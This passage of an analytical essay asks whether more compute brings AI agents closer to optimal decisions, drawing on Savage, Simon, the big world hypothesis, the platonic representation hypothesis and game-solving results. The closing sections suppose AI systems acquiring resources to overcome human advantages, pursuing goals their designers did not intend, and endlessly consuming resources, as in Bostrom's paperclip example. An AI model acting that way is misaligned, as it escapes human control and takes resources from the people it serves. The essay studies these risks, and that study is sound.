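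The score is harder to do without because it defines what a good move is. In Jeen's mixed-use building, a standard learning method called PPO cut emissions by 28% compared with the fixed rules, but the building was outside its target temperature range on 48% of days. Jeen could combine emissions and comfort into one number, but people running a real building may disagree about how to weigh them, and a better optimizer can't settle that disagreement.

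### Small worlds and good-enough choices

Exact optimization needs a simplified world, as Leonard Savage recognized in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In the ideal procedure he described, the decision-maker lists every possible state of the world and every available act, works out the consequence of each act in each state, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Savage thought nobody could follow this procedure for a whole life, or even to plan a picnic or play chess. It applies only in a "small world" that leaves out most of the detail.

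Savage's best-known example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash. That may be the best act in a world with only two states, a good egg and a bad one, but it may no longer be best if the world also includes a shortage of clean dishes or a guest in a hurry. Savage had no general rule for deciding how much to include in such a world.

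The picnic, however, is difficult because nobody has a complete list of its possible states, whereas the list for chess is complete but too long to work through. More compute helps a planner weigh the possibilities somebody has thought of, and may help find new ones, but the planner can't prove that none are missing.

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, concluded that people who can't find the best option settle for a good enough one, and in 1956 he named this satisficing. Chess was one of Simon's favorite examples because nothing is hidden from the players, yet they still can't calculate the best move. If a game on 64 squares is too large to calculate exactly, most everyday problems must be too. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that decision makers can find either the optimal solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one.

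Simon was right that exact calculation would remain out of reach for chess, but we can't infer from this how far good play falls short of optimal. Leela almost never errs in four-piece endings, though it doesn't calculate them exactly. Simon also expected people to raise their standards when good options are easy to find, so a satisficer with more compute might hold out for better options. We can therefore expect satisficing to leave a gap, but we can't predict whether it will be large enough to notice.

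### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who worked together on reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, argue that the gap will remain large. Their big world hypothesis (2024), as Jeen quotes it, is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The agent can't perceive the full state of the world or store the value or best action for every state. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), which summarizes an earlier talk by Javed, adds that the agent couldn't represent the optimal policy even with infinite data.

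Javed and Sutton argue that cheaper compute may not solve this problem, because the same progress also makes the world more complex. Better sensors record more detail, and Jeen notes that smartphone cameras can now generate more data in a week than it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Other agents become more complex too. A program can simulate a game of Go against a beginner by treating the beginner's moves as nearly random, but to simulate one against AlphaZero, it has to model AlphaZero.

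The argument about other agents is the stronger one. Suppose a million equally capable agents share a world, and each needs its whole capacity to model one of the others. When everyone's hardware doubles, each agent has twice the capacity, but the others are twice as hard to model, so it can still model only one in a million. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton concludes that no agent in such a world can claim to act optimally. Its approximations will be severe, so it must keep learning and fit them to the part of the world it is in. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. A chess tablebase doesn't need to do this, because the value of a position never changes.

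But more data doesn't always make a decision harder. A camera with twice the resolution records twice as many pixels of a red traffic light, and the driver should still stop. The Go example is also limited, because a player who knows the game-theoretic values doesn't need to predict AlphaZero. A move that preserves a win does so against every reply. Predicting the opponent matters for exploiting mistakes, and in dealings such as negotiation, where both parties can gain or both can lose. Finally, the share of agents one can model stays constant only if everyone's capacity grows at the same rate. An agent whose capacity grew much faster could model many of the others.

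Whether compute catches up is thus a question of two growth rates. The Hex experiments and the price of AI can illustrate this. In Hex, each added row and column takes about seven times as much training compute, and the price of a fixed AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a fixed budget really bought 13 times as much effective compute every year, the largest board a program could master would grow by

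log 13 / log 7 ≈ 1.3 rows a year

Now suppose that the task is a board ten rows larger than the program can master, and that the board keeps growing.

| Growth of the task, in rows per year | Shortfall after ten years | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7.6 years |
| 1 | 6.8 rows | 31 years |
| 1.3 | 10 rows | never |
| 2 | 16.8 rows | never |

Any growth faster than about 1.3 rows a year widens the gap, even though compute grows exponentially the whole time.

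The calculation combines two factors that measure different things. The factor of seven is for training compute, from one method on boards up to 9×9. The factor of 13 is a fall in the price of using language models, mostly due to better models and methods that wouldn't necessarily help with learning Hex. With cheaper hardware alone, at about 1.5-fold a year, the reachable board would grow by one row every five years. Nobody knows what corresponds to a row in a task like running a company. The example shows how the outcome depends on the two rates, but it can't be used to predict who wins the race.

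### An agent inside its own world

Unlike a tablebase, which is separate from the game it describes, an agent in the physical world is part of what it has to model. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that this is a problem because a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself.

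Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a mathematical setting in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. The environment must be able to run any computer program, and every part of it must follow the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its eight neighbors.

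An agent in this setting is a finite patch of the environment. Some of its cells receive observations, some output actions, and the rest serve as memory. At each step, the environment's own rule updates the memory and produces the next action. Finite memory has only finitely many states, so some patterns of behavior are too long for the agent to produce. This limit follows from the setting, whereas earlier work had to impose a limit on the agent's memory or compute by hand. Enlarging the agent doesn't remove the limit, since the environment is always larger.

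Lewandowski and colleagues then give the agent a goal, which they call interactivity. It depends on algorithmic complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence:

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior)

| Future behavior | K | K, given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | very small | very small | about 0 |
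| A million new coin flips | about a million bits | about a million bits | about 0 |
| A million coin flips repeated from before | about a million bits | very small | about a million bits |

An agent scores highly on interactivity only if its behavior is both complex and predictable from its history. The main theorem bounds the highest interactivity an agent can reach between αC and C, up to constants, where C is the agent's capacity and α is a fraction below one. More capacity therefore allows a higher score, and there is no finite capacity beyond which more is useless.

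A second theorem is that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. No program can compute K in general, so the theorem uses a practical version of interactivity, which compares the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor with those of a copy that keeps learning. If the agent stops learning, both copies make the same errors and its interactivity is zero.

In a test by Lewandowski and colleagues, an agent observed only its own actions. Networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, and deeper ones reached much higher levels. In networks with a standard nonlinear design, interactivity collapsed. The researchers suspect that instability in their training method may partly explain the collapse, so it is not good evidence that ordinary networks can't keep adapting.

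The theorems are also narrower than the phrase "the world is bigger" suggests. The second one holds almost by definition, since the score rewards learning. An agent in the Game of Life could achieve an ordinary goal, such as never losing at tic-tac-toe, with a small fixed memory and then permanently stop learning. The upper limit in the main theorem relies on the premise that the agent generates its own behavior. That is true in the experiment, but the definition of behavior also includes observations. A tiny agent that only watched a million random bits repeat would score about a million, because the formula uses the whole past, not just what the agent remembers.

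It is also doubtful that an agent needs complexity of this kind to be effective. *Complexity and Intelligence* raises this doubt about an older argument that an AI can't improve itself without taking in more information from outside. Tablebases are a good counterexample. The seven-piece chess tables are huge, but a short program can generate them from the rules, so their algorithmic complexity is small and doesn't reflect the months of computing that made them useful.

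### Could a large network capture what matters?

Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that as vision and language models grow, their internal representations become more alike, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their reasons are that fewer functions can solve many tasks than can solve one task, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks favor simple explanations.

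Games offer some evidence that playing well doesn't require storing every position. In the counter game, the rule about multiples of four replaces a whole table, and Jones's Hex networks played almost perfectly after seeing a tiny fraction of the possible positions. If the world has similar regularities, an agent could act well without storing most of it.

But a compact model of the world doesn't guarantee a compact way to find the best action. The rules of chess fit on a page and describe the game completely, yet nobody can calculate the value of the starting position from them. A network may also miss structure that exists, as the programs trained on Nim did. And models may resemble each other partly because people trained them on similar text and photographs, in which case their agreement reflects the data more than reality.

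Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, takes a position in between. Many processes are irreducible, meaning that we can only find out what they do by running them step by step. Among them are pockets where shortcuts exist, and Wolfram imagines that concepts correspond to these pockets. On this view, a larger network would find more shortcuts, but there would always be processes it couldn't shorten. This fits the record of games well, but we can't tell from it how many of the decisions people care about fall inside the pockets.

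### Good play before proof

Savage and Simon showed that people can't optimize exactly, but the record of games also shows that a program that can't prove anything may still play extremely well. Chinook outplayed every human about eleven years before anyone solved checkers, and Edax's estimates for the early positions in the Othello proof all turned out to be right.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the history of chess to suggest how arguments against superintelligence may age. It responds to *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society as electricity did and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. The parallel with chess is a fair warning against assuming that machines will stop at the human level, but it is less helpful as a guide to timing. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion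 within ten years, but it took forty.

The reply is weakest where an agent can't practice freely. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because losing did no harm and the rules determined who had won. An agent learning to run a hospital can't try millions of policies, and it may wait years to learn how one turned out. In the interview with Sutton, Javed says that self-driving car companies train in simulation, but engineers have to notice where the simulator is wrong and correct it. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators and correct them from experience. Even if this works, the agents will have to get that experience at the speed of the real world.

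### Being better than people

A system could fall far short of optimal performance and still outperform every human. Its lead over people may matter more to how dangerous it is than its distance from the optimum. The headroom, meaning the distance between human performance and the best possible performance, limits that lead. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two ways headroom can be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence can't do it well, like predicting the weather a month ahead.

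Their essay opens an AI Impacts investigation and is mostly about tasks that chaos makes hard, as in the pinball example. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some human behavior unpredictable even in principle, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its details are not, and that many tasks leave plenty of room for improvement.

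In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter objects that it conflates two claims. A superintelligence may be unable to predict everything and still be far better than people. Asked to solve a problem, it could come up with plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Professional pinball players already do this by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps where its path is predictable, which keeps it away from the disks.

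*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if unpredictability prevented effective planning, it would have prevented human planning as well. People can also control some chaotic systems, for example by vibrating a double pendulum fast enough to hold it upright. To show that headroom is small, one would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities. The post says there is no reason to assume this, but it gives no evidence that the remaining regularities are large or easy to exploit.

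Narayanan and Kapoor think headroom is small in some important areas. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes these predictions as already wrong or soon to be. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that we should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. This argument is strong as long as people add something to what the AI can do alone. In chess they no longer add much, because a grandmaster who overrules Stockfish usually picks a worse move.

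Yudkowsky's *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if we can't search through all its best strategies and can't easily prove that some event is impossible. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because people can search it completely, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the game. In a rich domain, a smarter opponent may have a winning strategy that nobody has thought of. This is a good reason for caution when someone claims that a system is safe because it has no way to cause harm. But the definition doesn't show that a winning strategy exists, or that a system with a given amount of compute would find it.

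The outcome of a contest also depends on what each side starts with. KataGo lost two of three games to Shin Jin-seo when Shin started with two extra stones. In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with most of the factories, weapons and money, which may be a larger advantage than two stones. Nobody knows how much more skilled the AI system would have to be to overcome that advantage, and it could also gain resources gradually without open conflict.

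### Winning reliably and wanting more

In the theory of solved games, a win is worth 1 and no outcome is worth more. A program that maximizes its chance of winning may therefore play the same moves as one that stops at the first safe win. Error rates measure how reliably a program wins, but they don't show whether it would keep collecting something if more were always better.

Suppose a Go player can choose between a move that wins by one point 99% of the time and a move that wins by twenty points 95% of the time, with every loss by one point. A player who maximizes the chance of winning chooses the one-point win, and a player who maximizes the expected margin chooses the twenty-point win. A satisficer content with a 90% chance of winning takes whichever move it considers first. If the player chooses the one-point win, we can rule out the margin maximizer but not the satisficer. The tests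 of KataGo's endgame moves left a similar doubt about why it gave up points.

A program's goal depends largely on what its training rewards. AlphaZero was rewarded for game results, so more compute made it better at winning. If it had been rewarded for the margin of victory, the same compute would have gone into winning by more points. A trained program may also learn something other than what its designers meant to reward, and a low error rate on the original task may not reveal this.

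A limited goal doesn't guarantee limited effort, either. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make a fixed number of paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. A player with a tablebase has no reason to keep checking, because the tablebase gives the exact value of the position. KataGo only has estimates, and a longer search might always improve them slightly.

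The user sets a limit on how long KataGo searches, and no move in Go can get it more hardware. When it reaches the limit, KataGo plays the move its search favored. In an open environment, the available actions can include getting more time, money or computing power, so board games can't test whether a capable system would keep acquiring them.

Imperfect play isn't evidence that a system is aiming for less than the best result. KataGo lost its rings of stones because it evaluated them wrongly, not because it was playing for less than a win. A system with an unlimited goal can make the same kind of mistake and still seek more, however much it already has.
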